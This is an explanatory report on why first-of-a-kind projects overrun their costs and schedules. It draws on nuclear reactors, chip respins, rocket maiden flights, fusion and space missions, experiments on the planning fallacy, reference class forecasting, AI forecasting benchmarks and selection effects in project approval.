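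The cost penalty for building smaller reactors may be lower in practice. Liu found that size made little difference to the cost of Chinese reactors, and that larger American and French reactors often cost more per kilowatt because they were more complex. But nobody has yet shown that reactor factories can achieve a learning rate of 20%. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) says the industry still has to test whether new designs can avoid past delays and overruns.

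### Knowledge of the design and a trained workforce

A company can send improved drawings and test results to any builder. Experienced welders, inspectors and suppliers are harder to move, and they find other work when construction stops.

If a repeat build goes better even with a new workforce, the first unit probably suffered from incomplete knowledge of the design. If the improvement disappears when the workforce changes, the cause was institutional and had more to do with skills and suppliers.

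The Hualong One, a Chinese reactor design, costs about $2 per watt in China and twice that in Pakistan, according to Liu. The comparison is rough, but the Pakistani plants could use the same design, so the extra cost probably comes mostly from suppliers, labour and other local conditions.

China's first AP1000s took about nine years to build, while Chinese reactors usually take five to six. As at Taishan, an experienced workforce could not prevent the delays. The builders of the first Hualong One were also experienced, but they had much less new equipment to work with because the design evolved from earlier Chinese reactors. That reactor was finished on time, according to Ng in the *South China Morning Post*.

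*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* models the cost of future American AP1000s. It starts from about $15,000 per kilowatt at Vogtle and projects $10,000 for the next two-reactor plant, then $7,800 and $6,200. By the tenth plant, projected costs are 64% lower. Less rework accounts for 35 percentage points of this reduction, better labour productivity for 16, and experience and standard designs for 13. The researchers chose the model's assumptions partly to reproduce Vogtle's cost, so these projections are not evidence that the savings will occur.

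Comparing a first plant with a cheaper second one does not show whether anyone could have avoided the first plant's rework. The second plant avoids rework partly because the drawings are now complete, and Vogtle's owners could have finished the drawings before they built the first. But the second plant also benefits from pumps that have passed their tests, and engineers could get those results only by running full-size pumps.

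Companies can also lose what they have learned. In *Industry Information Practices and the Failure to Remember*, RAND combined three studies of pioneer chemical plants with an assessment of how 19 firms handled information. Myers and Argüden (1984), in *Capturing pioneer plant experience*, considered what this meant for synthetic fuel projects. World Nuclear Association's *Lesson learning in Nuclear Construction* advises owners to allow more time for design and construction when knowledge is missing because the industry has forgotten it or the project is the first of its kind. Either gap can cause the same delay, but better records and steady work could have preserved what was forgotten.

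After a long break in construction, recent nuclear projects in Europe and North America have helped to rebuild supply chains, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). A company that orders the next reactor at once keeps its workforce but may copy undiscovered faults. If it waits for several years of operation, it may have to train new crews. China was able to leave 13 years between the starts of its two AP1000 series because its nuclear companies kept building other reactors.

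## How often heavily simulated designs work at the first trial

The AP1000's builders needed a full-size test loop to find the faults in its coolant pumps. Designers in some other fields can calculate far more in advance. Chip designers simulate almost every circuit, rocket engineers model each second of a flight, and fusion researchers run simulations on some of the world's most powerful computers. First trials in these fields are the best available evidence of what calculation can achieve before construction, although all three also rely on measurements from earlier hardware.

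### First-silicon success

A chip designer writes a description of what the circuit should do, and software turns it into a layout of transistors. A factory then prints the layout onto silicon. If the finished chip has a serious fault, the company corrects the design and pays to manufacture the chip again, which the industry calls a respin. First-silicon success means a chip reaches production without a respin.

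Mistakes are expensive, so projects spend about half their time on verification (checking the design), according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Yet in September, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) showed that only 5% of participants working on chips had reported first-silicon success that year. Siemens sells verification software and has run the survey since 2007, more recently with the Wilson Research Group.

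| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 30–33% |
| 2018 | 26% |
| 2020 | 32% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The figures up to 2018 come from Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing results from before 2024 with those from 2024 onward, because in 2024 the survey stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a commercial sample provider. This change does not affect the fall from 14% to 5%. But only 320 participants in 2026 worked on chips of this kind, so 5% is about 16 people, and unusually many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators.

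Some respins are planned. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that some large chipmakers budget for as many as four respins. These companies treat the first version as a prototype.

### Logic errors and physical effects in chips

A digital circuit follows exact rules, so in principle a designer can find every logic error without manufacturing anything, but simulation can cover only a sample of the possible cases. A circuit with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a circuit always has some property, such as never sending two messages down one wire at once, but an engineer has to think of the property first.

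Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, caught many such errors in a detector chip called MOSAIX before sending it for manufacture. *Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026) traces a wave of them to missing or poorly documented specifications. Proving that a circuit matches its specification does not reveal errors in the specification itself. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey involved design errors caused by changes in the specification.

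Separate teams may also make conflicting assumptions. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct and the software starts in emulation, but the product fails when the parts run together under real conditions. A better reasoner could catch many of these conflicts if someone had written the assumptions down.

The behaviour of analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as radio waves, is harder to calculate because it depends on stray electrical effects between neighbouring wires and on small variations in manufacturing. Siemens' *Part 12* (2020) reports that analogue tuning contributed to 41% of respins. Dempsey's *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (2020) reports that this was almost twice the 2018 share. Logic flaws were still the most common cause. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) found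 the analogue problem again, in chips of almost every generation of manufacturing technology.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much eliminating logic errors would have raised first-silicon success. In 2020, 68% of projects needed a respin. If 41% of those had an analogue flaw serious enough to require a respin by itself, about 28% of all projects would have needed one even with no other errors. First-silicon success could then have risen from 32% to at most 72%. The true ceiling was probably lower, because power, timing and manufacturing problems also cause respins. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that, more recently, logic errors have held steady or declined as a share of causes, while yield and reliability problems have grown.

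Another CERN chip, the ABCStar, had a fault that was partly logical and partly physical. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (Ashmanskas, Botte and colleagues, 2026) describes wafers on which as few as 2% of the chips worked, when the team had expected 90%. The chip reused memory blocks that had worked reliably in earlier designs, but the new circuitry around them left signals barely enough time to arrive before the next clock tick. Most batches of silicon were fast enough, but one had slower transistors, and the memory returned wrong bits.

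The engineers missed the problem at first because they had developed their tests at 1.5 volts rather than the intended 1.2, and transistors switch faster at higher voltage. Raising the operating voltage to 1.25 volts fixed most of the failing chips, and about 86% of all the chips eventually passed as fully functional. A stricter timing analysis might have revealed the thin margin, but only manufacturing could show that a batch would come out that slow.

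*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, argues that avoiding respins may matter more than speeding up any single design task. It gives the expected time to a working chip as:

E[delivery time] = E[first-pass time] + Σ P(respin k) × E[delay from respin k]

Suppose the first pass takes 18 months and there is a 60% chance of a respin that adds six months. The expected time is 18 + 0.6 × 6, or 21.6 months. An extra month of checking that halves the chance of a respin would lower this to 19 + 0.3 × 6, or 20.8 months. The paper does not claim that current AI systems achieve such a reduction.

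### Maiden flights of rockets

A rocket's first flight is a harsher test because a single fault can destroy the vehicle. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* gives results for new orbital rockets from 2010 to March 2025.

| Flight | Rockets that flew | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Second | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| Third | 18 | 1 | 6% |
| Fourth | 13 | 2 | 15% |
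| Fifth | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Some of this improvement occurs because companies gave up or went bankrupt after early failures, which leaves the better rockets in the later rows. The definition of failure is also strict enough to include the first Ariane 6, which reached orbit and released several satellites before its upper stage failed to complete the mission.

The success rate of first flights has hardly changed in decades. The Space Review counted 14 failures in 29 first flights of truly new rockets between 1980 and early 2002, or 48%. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* reported signs of improvement after 2000, based on only ten flights. Computers became much more powerful over this period. Better simulation may have helped, and the arrival of many small new companies may have hidden the gain, but there is no sign that simulation made first flights dependable.

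Experience made a large difference. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) covers early flights of new rockets from 1980 to 2002. Organisations that had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. If experience had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. China's state space industry also succeeded at the first attempt with all five of its new Long March rockets in Slingshot's table.

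New and experienced developers know the same physics, but experienced ones also have measurements from earlier flights, proven parts and a practised workforce. These figures can't show how much each of these advantages contributes.

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), Cross and Vesely, who worked for NASA, found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights by experienced American developers. This 10% rate is much lower than the other rates because most of the rockets were modified from existing ones. Three failures occurred when stages separated, three when the nose fairing came off and three in upper-stage engines. The other six involved first-stage engines, electronics, a solid rocket motor and steering.

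Stage separation happens once, at high speed and in thin air or vacuum, and an upper-stage engine must start in similar conditions. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but reproducing everything at once is hard. Cross and Vesely report that conventional risk calculations have consistently underestimated early failures. Such calculations usually describe a mature rocket, from which earlier flights have removed many design and installation errors. In Cross and Vesely's own model, the chance of failure falls from about 1 in 7 on the first flight to 1 in 75 after ten successes.

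### Learning from flights or analysing before one

SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. On the third flight, the first stage bumped into the second just after they separated, because a new engine kept producing a little thrust after shutdown. Air pressure had masked this thrust on the ground, but in space it was enough to push the first stage forward. SpaceX lengthened the delay before separation, made almost no other changes, and succeeded less than two months later.

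Engineers could have calculated that leftover thrust if they had thought to. But a new rocket has thousands of such details to check, and engineers learned from one flight which of them mattered.

NASA took the opposite approach with its Space Launch System (SLS). The rocket's first flight successfully sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in November 2022. By then, NASA had spent more than $20 billion on the rocket, and the flight came about six years after the date Congress had set. NASA also relied on existing hardware and physical tests in addition to analysis. The main engines and much of the booster design came from the Space Shuttle, and engineers fired the complete core stage on a test stand. The first firing was planned to last eight minutes but shut down after about one.

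SpaceX flew its much larger Starship in April 2023, expecting to lose it, and it exploded after about four minutes. Starship had flown 11 times by October 2025. Several ships broke up, including three in a row in early 2025, but SpaceX learned to catch the returning booster with its launch tower. Starship is meant to be fully reusable, a harder goal, so comparing the two programmes does not show which method is cheaper. Repeated flight suits a company that can afford to lose vehicles, but NASA could not easily have done the same with an SLS that costs over $2 billion to build.

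### The National Ignition Facility

At the National Ignition Facility in California, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory use 192 laser beams to compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel about two millimetres wide. The beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner wall, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer shell, and the recoil drives the fuel inward until it is hot and dense enough for fusion. Ignition occurs when fusion heats the fuel faster than it can cool. A shot usually counts as ignition if it releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

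The laboratory's simulations, which drew on decades of nuclear weapons research, indicated that the facility would ignite its fuel. The ignition campaign of 2010 to 2012 failed to do so. Its best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy, compared with the million or more that its planners expected from ignition. The pressure in the fuel reached about a third to a half of the level needed for ignition.

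The laws of physics in the simulations were mostly right, but several details were missing or wrong:

- The capsule hung in a plastic membrane less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. Designers had treated it as unimportant, but it left a dent in the imploding shell.
- Gas inside the metal cylinder scattered some of the laser light and shifted energy between beams, so the X-rays pushed harder on some sides of the capsule than on others.
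- Small bumps on the capsule grew faster than expected and mixed shell material into the fuel, which cooled it.

Uneven pressure does so much harm because the fuel has to shrink a great deal. If its radius falls by a factor of 30 and one side moves 1% faster than the rest, that side ends up ahead by about 1% of the original radius, which is nearly 30% of the final radius and leaves the fuel badly lopsided.

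Over the next ten years, the team changed the laser pulse, replaced the plastic capsule with diamond, used less gas and made the tube that fills the capsule thinner. A shot in August 2021 released 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. When the team tried to repeat it, the best result was only about half as good, mainly because the capsules were not identical. The designers responded with a thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy, to make the implosion less sensitive to such flaws. On 5 December 2022 the facility finally achieved ignition, with 3.15 megajoules out for 2.05 in. (The lasers themselves drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.)

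By then, Livermore researchers had a better way to predict results. They ran many simulations with different values for the things they could not measure, such as the size of capsule defects, and trained a neural network to imitate the simulations quickly. They then used the results of earlier shots to work out which values were plausible. A few days before the December shot, they used this model to estimate that the new design had a more than 70% chance of ignition.

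That forecast was good, but one success is weak evidence for a probability. A team at the University of Rochester ran a stronger test on OMEGA, a smaller laser. The researchers fitted a statistical formula to predict measured results from simulated ones, used it to choose new designs, and tripled the laser's fusion output. In both laboratories, the simulations became much more useful after researchers used data from shots that had fallen short to correct the predictions.

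### Curiosity and Webb

NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012 by a method nobody had used before. A rocket-powered frame called a sky crane hovered above the ground and lowered the 900-kilogram rover on cables. NASA could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth because Earth's gravity is stronger and its air much thicker, so engineers simulated it and tested the parts separately. They opened the parachute in a huge wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet.

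Some of these tests led NASA to change the design. The heat shield's original material failed in a jet of hot gas, and NASA had to choose another. Problems with motors and electronics then contributed to a two-year delay, and the mission's cost rose from about $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. NASA could also use data from earlier Mars landings, and the parachute and descent engines were based on those of the Viking landers of the 1970s.

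The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, had to unfold its mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court where no repair crew could reach it. NASA had identified 344 items whose individual failure could end or cripple the mission, and all of them worked. If each item had been 99.9% reliable, independently of the others, the chance of complete success would have been only 71%. At 99.99% reliability, it would have been 97%.

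Webb succeeded at its first trial in space because engineers had spent years building and testing hardware, as well as calculating, which exposed many of the failures on the ground. They unfolded the real sunshield several times and found tears in it. After a 2018 test that imitated the noise of a launch, technicians discovered that screws and washers had come off the sunshield's covers. An independent review board estimated that this and other human errors had cost about $600 million and 18 months. Webb cost about $10 billion in total and launched 14 years later than first planned.

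Careful preparation does not always prevent failure. In 2016 the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander swung under its parachute faster than engineers had allowed for. This kept a motion sensor at its maximum reading for about a second, which led the computer to calculate that the lander was already below the surface of Mars. The computer released the parachute at an altitude of nearly four kilometres, and the lander crashed.

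### Hardware designed by software

In June 2024 LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, tested a rocket engine designed by a program called Noyron. Noyron generates a complete shape from a list of requirements, using engineering rules and physical formulas that people wrote. LEAP 71 said this engine took less than two weeks from specification to manufacture. A German firm printed it in copper, and Airborne Engineering, an outside test company in England, fired it. The engine worked at the first attempt and then ran for 12 seconds at its full thrust of about half a tonne.

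This is an impressive result for so little design time, but the engine was small, burned familiar propellants and ran only briefly. A single success also gives little idea of how often such designs would fail.

Researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a more detailed case in a peer-reviewed journal later that year. They trained a neural network to predict how radio-frequency circuits of almost any shape would behave, then used it to generate layouts that a human would be unlikely to draw. They had some of the chips manufactured, and their measured performance was close to the predictions. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, cautioned that the method also produced faulty designs, which people still had to correct.

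Both systems worked in fields where engineers already had good equations and plenty of measurements. Neither has yet produced a large machine with several unproven technologies, the kind whose first trials usually go wrong.

### Three limits on simulation

A simulation needs measured inputs, such as the strength of an alloy at working temperature or the friction of damp straw. If nobody has measured them, the engineer has to guess, and a faster computer does not make the guess more accurate. RAND found that in process plants, balances measured at earlier plants were a better guide than calculated ones. Analogue chip designers have the same problem. Björn Zeugmann of the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Mixed Messages Complicate Mixed-Signal*, that designers check detailed models against measurements of real silicon before relying on the models.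 A good theory can sometimes replace a measurement, but often only after other measurements have confirmed the theory.

Engineers can also leave out a mechanism that matters, as with Falcon 1's leftover thrust and the membrane at the National Ignition Facility. A complete model of even a small machine would be impossibly slow, so they decide in advance what to ignore. Sometimes the physics is familiar, and someone more thorough could have noticed the omission. In other cases the effect is poorly understood. For example, stacking chips on top of one another puts them under mechanical stress, and Sathish Balasubramanian of Siemens told Semiconductor Engineering that people do not yet know how this affects performance.

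Some systems are so sensitive that even a complete model with good measurements cannot predict them for long. If a small error doubles every second, an error of one part in a million reaches 100% in about 20 seconds. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions, which is often expensive, delays this by only about 3.3 seconds. Turbulent flow and the growth of bumps on a fusion capsule behave roughly like this until the growth slows.

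Engineers can often design around such sensitivity without predicting the details. Nobody at Livermore could forecast the effect of every flaw in a capsule, but a thicker shell and more laser energy made the flaws matter less. The extra 0.05 volts did the same for the ABCStar. These margins add cost or weight, and designers can set them too low if they don't know how much real parts vary, as the ABCStar team learned from a bad batch of wafers.

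## Experiments on how people predict cost and time

Engineers who set a safety margin or contingency must judge how far the project will depart from their plan. Psychologists have tested how well people make such judgements, mostly with students and short tasks. Their experiments are the most direct evidence that some overruns have a cognitive cause.

### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information that forecasters can use. Singular information describes the case itself, such as a building's drawings and list of suppliers. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how long comparable buildings took. People rely too much on singular information and neglect distributional information, so they expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects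 ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy.

Reasoning from the details tends to produce low estimates because many things have to go right. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Suppose there are ten such independent risks, each with a 10% chance of happening. A planner could reasonably expect to avoid any one of them, but the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

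Adding extra time to an estimate rarely corrects the planning fallacy, because people stay too close to their first figure. Kahneman and Tversky also report that the fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating. They recommend asking how long similar projects usually take, which a planner can answer without knowing what will go wrong.

### Students' theses and assignments

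Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested these ideas in five studies, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They first asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses.

| What the students assumed | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
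| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

Fewer than half the students finished even by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. However, students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

The next study covered everyday tasks. Students expected to finish a piece of schoolwork in 5.8 days and took 10.7. On average, they were 74% certain of meeting their predictions, but only 37% did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to make a good impression probably doesn't explain the error.

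Buehler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud as they made a prediction. About 71% of their remarks concerned plans for finishing the work, 3% possible obstacles and 1% past problems. Students tended to blame their own past lateness on temporary causes specific to that task, but did this less when explaining a friend's lateness. Similarly, the chemical companies in RAND's study fixed the immediate cause of a failure and felt confident about the next plant.

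In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial and predicted when they would finish it. One group predicted without any prompt. A second group first recalled when they usually finished such assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average error in either direction |
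|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled the past and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made little difference unless students also applied it to the current task. Students who did so were no longer too optimistic on average, but their individual predictions were no more accurate. If two students each take seven days and both predict five, each prediction is two days too low. If one predicts five and the other nine, the average is right, but each prediction is still off by two days. The students who applied their past experience also did not finish any sooner.

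Outsiders had the opposite bias. Other students who were given information about members of the unprompted group predicted an average of 8.5 days, but the actual average was 6.8. The outsiders paid much more attention to past performance and possible obstacles than the people doing the work did, but their predictions were no more accurate.

### When the bias shrinks or reverses

Later research found that optimism depends heavily on the task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) reviewed studies from many fields and report in *Time Predictions* that people have no general tendency to predict too little time. The average error was about 20–30%, but estimates were too high about as often as too low. People tended to overestimate the time needed for small tasks and underestimate it for large ones. Among software projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun was about 20%.

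Laboratory tasks are usually short and contain few surprises, which may explain why predictions for them are often unbiased. Predictions also depend on the consequences of being late. For instance, people tend to overestimate how long a task will take when an underestimate would leave angry customers waiting for food.

Some remedies for overoptimism have not worked consistently. An earlier experiment found that students became less optimistic about an exam after listing reasons they might do poorly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat this result and failed, though they presented their attempt only as a conference poster, *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

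Telling people how long earlier tasks actually took before asking for a prediction has worked better. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld did this in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* to test whether people predict badly because they misremember those durations. If faulty memory is the problem, a company needs written records, because asking an experienced engineer to think back will not help much.

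Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules*, paid participants both for accurate estimates and for doing the task well. Telling them the average time the task had taken in the past reduced both the bias and the size of individual errors. A more detailed description of the task removed the average bias, but estimates became more scattered and individual errors did not shrink. Participants were about equally confident whatever information they had, so a manager cannot use an estimator's confidence to judge an estimate. The historical average was unusually helpful because it came from the same task, and the builder of a new type of plant has no such figure.

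Repeating a task does not always correct a bad estimate. *About time* (Dodd, 2025) describes another experiment by the same team, in which 93 people did a simple maths task four times. Before the first estimate, the researchers asked one group whether the task would take more or less than three minutes, and another whether it would take more or less than 20 minutes. The three-minute group underestimated the time in all four rounds and the 20-minute group overestimated it, although both groups took the same time on average. A chief executive who asks whether a plant could open in five years may influence the planners' estimates in a similar way.

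### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the advice to look at similar projects into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a group of finished projects, lists their overruns and raises the new estimate by enough to cover the overruns in a chosen share of those projects. This increase is called an uplift.

The table uses ten invented past projects and a new project with an estimate of $500 million.

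| Past cost overrun | Share of past projects an uplift of this size would cover | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 10% | $475m |
| 0% | 20% | $500m |
| 10% | 30% | $550m |
| 15% | 40% | $575m |
| 25% | 50% | $625m |
| 40% | 60% | $700m |
| 50% | 70% | $750m |
| 80% | 80% | $900m |
| 120% | 90% | $1,100m |
| 265% | 100% | $1,825m |

As Budzier explains in *Challenges, Causes, Cures*, the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the owner will accept. An owner who accepts a 50% risk adds 25% and budgets $625 million. One who accepts only a 20% risk adds 80% and budgets $900 million. A government that pays for many such projects may instead budget for the average overrun of 60% and set aside $800 million for each. Leaving out the worst of the ten projects would lower that average to 37%.

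Kahneman and Tversky proposed a longer version that also uses what engineers know about the particular project. The forecaster starts with the average for the class and moves towards the engineers' prediction, but only as far as such predictions have proved reliable. If the class average is an overrun of 60%, the engineers expect 10%, and the reliability of their past predictions is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is 60 + 0.3 × (10 − 60), or 45%. With a reliability of zero, it would stay at 60%. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and Lorko and colleagues wrote more than 40 years later that it had still received little testing.

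### Official use in Britain

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003. The American Planning Association also recommended the method, but it is not widely used in the United States. Park asks whether a technique designed to correct honest mistakes can succeed in the public sector, where estimates are also political. An official who wants a project approved could choose a flattering reference class or lower the original estimate to offset the uplift that the method adds.

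The policy saves money only if the higher budget leads to a different decision, for example if a minister cancels a poor project or chooses a simpler design. A fall in British overruns since 2003 would not prove that the policy had saved money, because a higher budget reduces the overrun without reducing the project's cost.

A larger budget could make a project more expensive. In another experiment Dodd describes, 198 people did a search task. Those paid only for accurate estimates predicted longer times than a group working as fast as possible needed, then slowed down to match their predictions. Those paid for both speed and accuracy worked faster, and their estimates were often very good. Contractors who know about a large contingency might behave like the people paid only for accuracy, so an owner may need to control who can spend it.

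The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* notes that projects using traditional methods have had large overruns, though those methods can estimate the median or most likely cost accurately. In the invented table, a planner who correctly predicted the middle of the range, an overrun of about 33%, would still have predicted much less than the average of 60%. A planner could make this error without being optimistic about the typical project, by planning for the typical case in a fat-tailed distribution.

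Large overruns are not universal. Chapman reports that Swedish road and rail projects usually met their budgets, with a typical overrun of only 2.7% for roads, and takes this as evidence against the view that optimism and deliberate understatement of costs are widespread. The Swedish record suggests that planners of large public works can produce good estimates, although roads are a familiar technology and a low typical figure doesn't rule out a few very large overruns.

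### From students to engineering teams

The student experiments differ from engineering projects in what people had to predict. The tutorial in the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues took only about an hour, yet students finished it nearly seven days later on average, so they were mostly predicting when they would get round to it. A reactor's designers have to predict how long difficult work will take and whether the equipment will function at all.

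Deadlines also influenced the students more than they expected. In the study of everyday tasks, students with an external deadline predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days. They took 11.0 days, slightly less than the average deadline of 12.9. Construction contracts also have deadlines, but if a pump has failed its tests, a builder cannot meet the deadline by working late the night before.

Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Kidd, in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. The engineers made their predictions in groups, whose judgements are often more extreme than those of individuals, so assigning the estimate to a committee does not necessarily prevent underestimation. They were repairing existing equipment, so unproven technology is unlikely to explain their errors.

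The experiments support a cognitive cause of overruns, but they cannot show how much of a 100% overrun on a new plant that cause explains. Large projects also have professional estimators, outside reviewers and formal approvals, which could correct an individual's optimism or add pressure to keep the estimate low. Data on finished projects cannot easily separate these effects, because an honest mistake and a deliberate understatement can produce the same low estimate.

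### The reference class for a new design

Kahneman and Tversky recognised that a truly new design has no close predecessors, and they suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of absolute costs. A new reactor and a new chemical plant have little in common physically, but the owners of both approved an estimate before the design was complete.

The choice of reference class can still change the forecast a great deal. In the Oxford group's data, the average overrun was 120% for nuclear power and 18% for thermal power. The developer of a small reactor estimated at $1 billion could expect a final cost of $2.2 billion or $1.18 billion, depending on the class. The developer might argue that factory-made modules make the project more like thermal power, but nobody can test that claim until several units exist.

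A broad reference class has more cases but mixes very different projects, while a narrow one may contain only two or three. RAND's cost equation partly avoids this problem by adjusting for differences between plants. Ramana's warning about India's fast breeder budget showed that even a rough comparison can be useful.

### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers have also begun to compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters. In ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both estimate the probabilities of future events. The institute grades them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjustment for question difficulty, the best AI system scored 0.101 and a group of superforecasters,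 people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, scored 0.081. The institute's trend line for AI systems at the time reached the superforecasters' score in late 2026.

ForecastBench mostly covers subjects such as economic statistics, share prices and political events. Many of these have plenty of past data, and their outcomes are known within months, whereas the cost of a new reactor may not be known for 15 years. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence that a system could predict such a cost. The test also does not measure whether the forecasts improved anyone's decisions.

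In a closer test, researchers would give an AI system the documents available when finished projects were approved, and ask it to predict each project's final cost and opening date. They would need projects whose outcomes were not in the system's training data, such as the confidential ones that RAND used. To test whether the forecasts also improved the projects, owners would have to use them on some projects but not on similar ones, then compare the final costs of the plants.

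## How selection and incentives produce overruns without misjudgement

Unbiased forecasters can still have a long record of overruns, because owners use cost estimates to decide what to build, and this favours projects whose estimates happen to be too low.

### Why the cheapest option tends to overrun

Suppose a company is considering five designs for a plant. Each would cost $100 million, but nobody knows this. Separate teams estimate the costs, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20 million.

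The company builds the design with the lowest estimate. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages 100 − 1.163 × 20, or about $77 million. The plant costs $100 million, 30% more than that average. It comes in under budget only if all five estimates are too high, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

The four rejected estimates average about $106 million, which offsets the error in the chosen one. But the company never builds those designs, so it never finds out that their estimates were too high.

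The effect grows with the uncertainty of the estimates:

| Standard deviation of errors | Average lowest estimate | Overrun against that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | $94m | 6% |
| $10m | $88m | 13% |
| $20m | $77m | 30% |
| $30m | $65m | 54% |

The gap also grows with the number of options. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, calculate that it averages 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options and 1.74 with fifteen.

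New designs have the most uncertain estimates, so selection should affect them most. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1984) made this argument about privately financed first-of-a-kind projects, whose overruns were nearly as large as those on defence contracts. The published version, *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects* (1986), concludes that owners build the projects most likely to overrun.

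RAND's data on pioneer plants fit this account, since the earliest estimates were the lowest and varied the most relative to their average. But the same pattern would appear if estimators left out items that nobody had designed yet, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Deception or selection

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that approved projects can disappoint on average even when planners make unbiased predictions of each project's payoff. In their model, a higher predicted payoff makes approval more likely, and this selection produces the disappointment even if other considerations also influence the decision. A stricter approval threshold makes the disappointment larger. Selection can therefore explain a persistent error in one direction, which Flyvbjerg has argued points to bias or deception because honest mistakes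 would scatter around zero.

To find out how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's national investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest predicted ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% led to an average cost overrun of about 15%, and a standard deviation of 50% led to an average overrun of about 30%. The effect was smaller when the projects differed more in their true costs and benefits, because the best ones then stood out despite the errors.

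Eliasson and Fosgerau cite 21 studies in which average overruns ranged from 0% to 50%. Selection alone could produce averages in that range, but they do not claim that it did, and they accept that deception occurs.

Selection is a less convincing explanation for the largest average overruns. For the five-design example to produce nuclear power's 120% average overrun, the errors in the estimates would need a standard deviation of about $47 million on a $100 million plant. A government deciding on one reactor may also have few similar alternatives, although others may have dropped out before anyone published an estimate.

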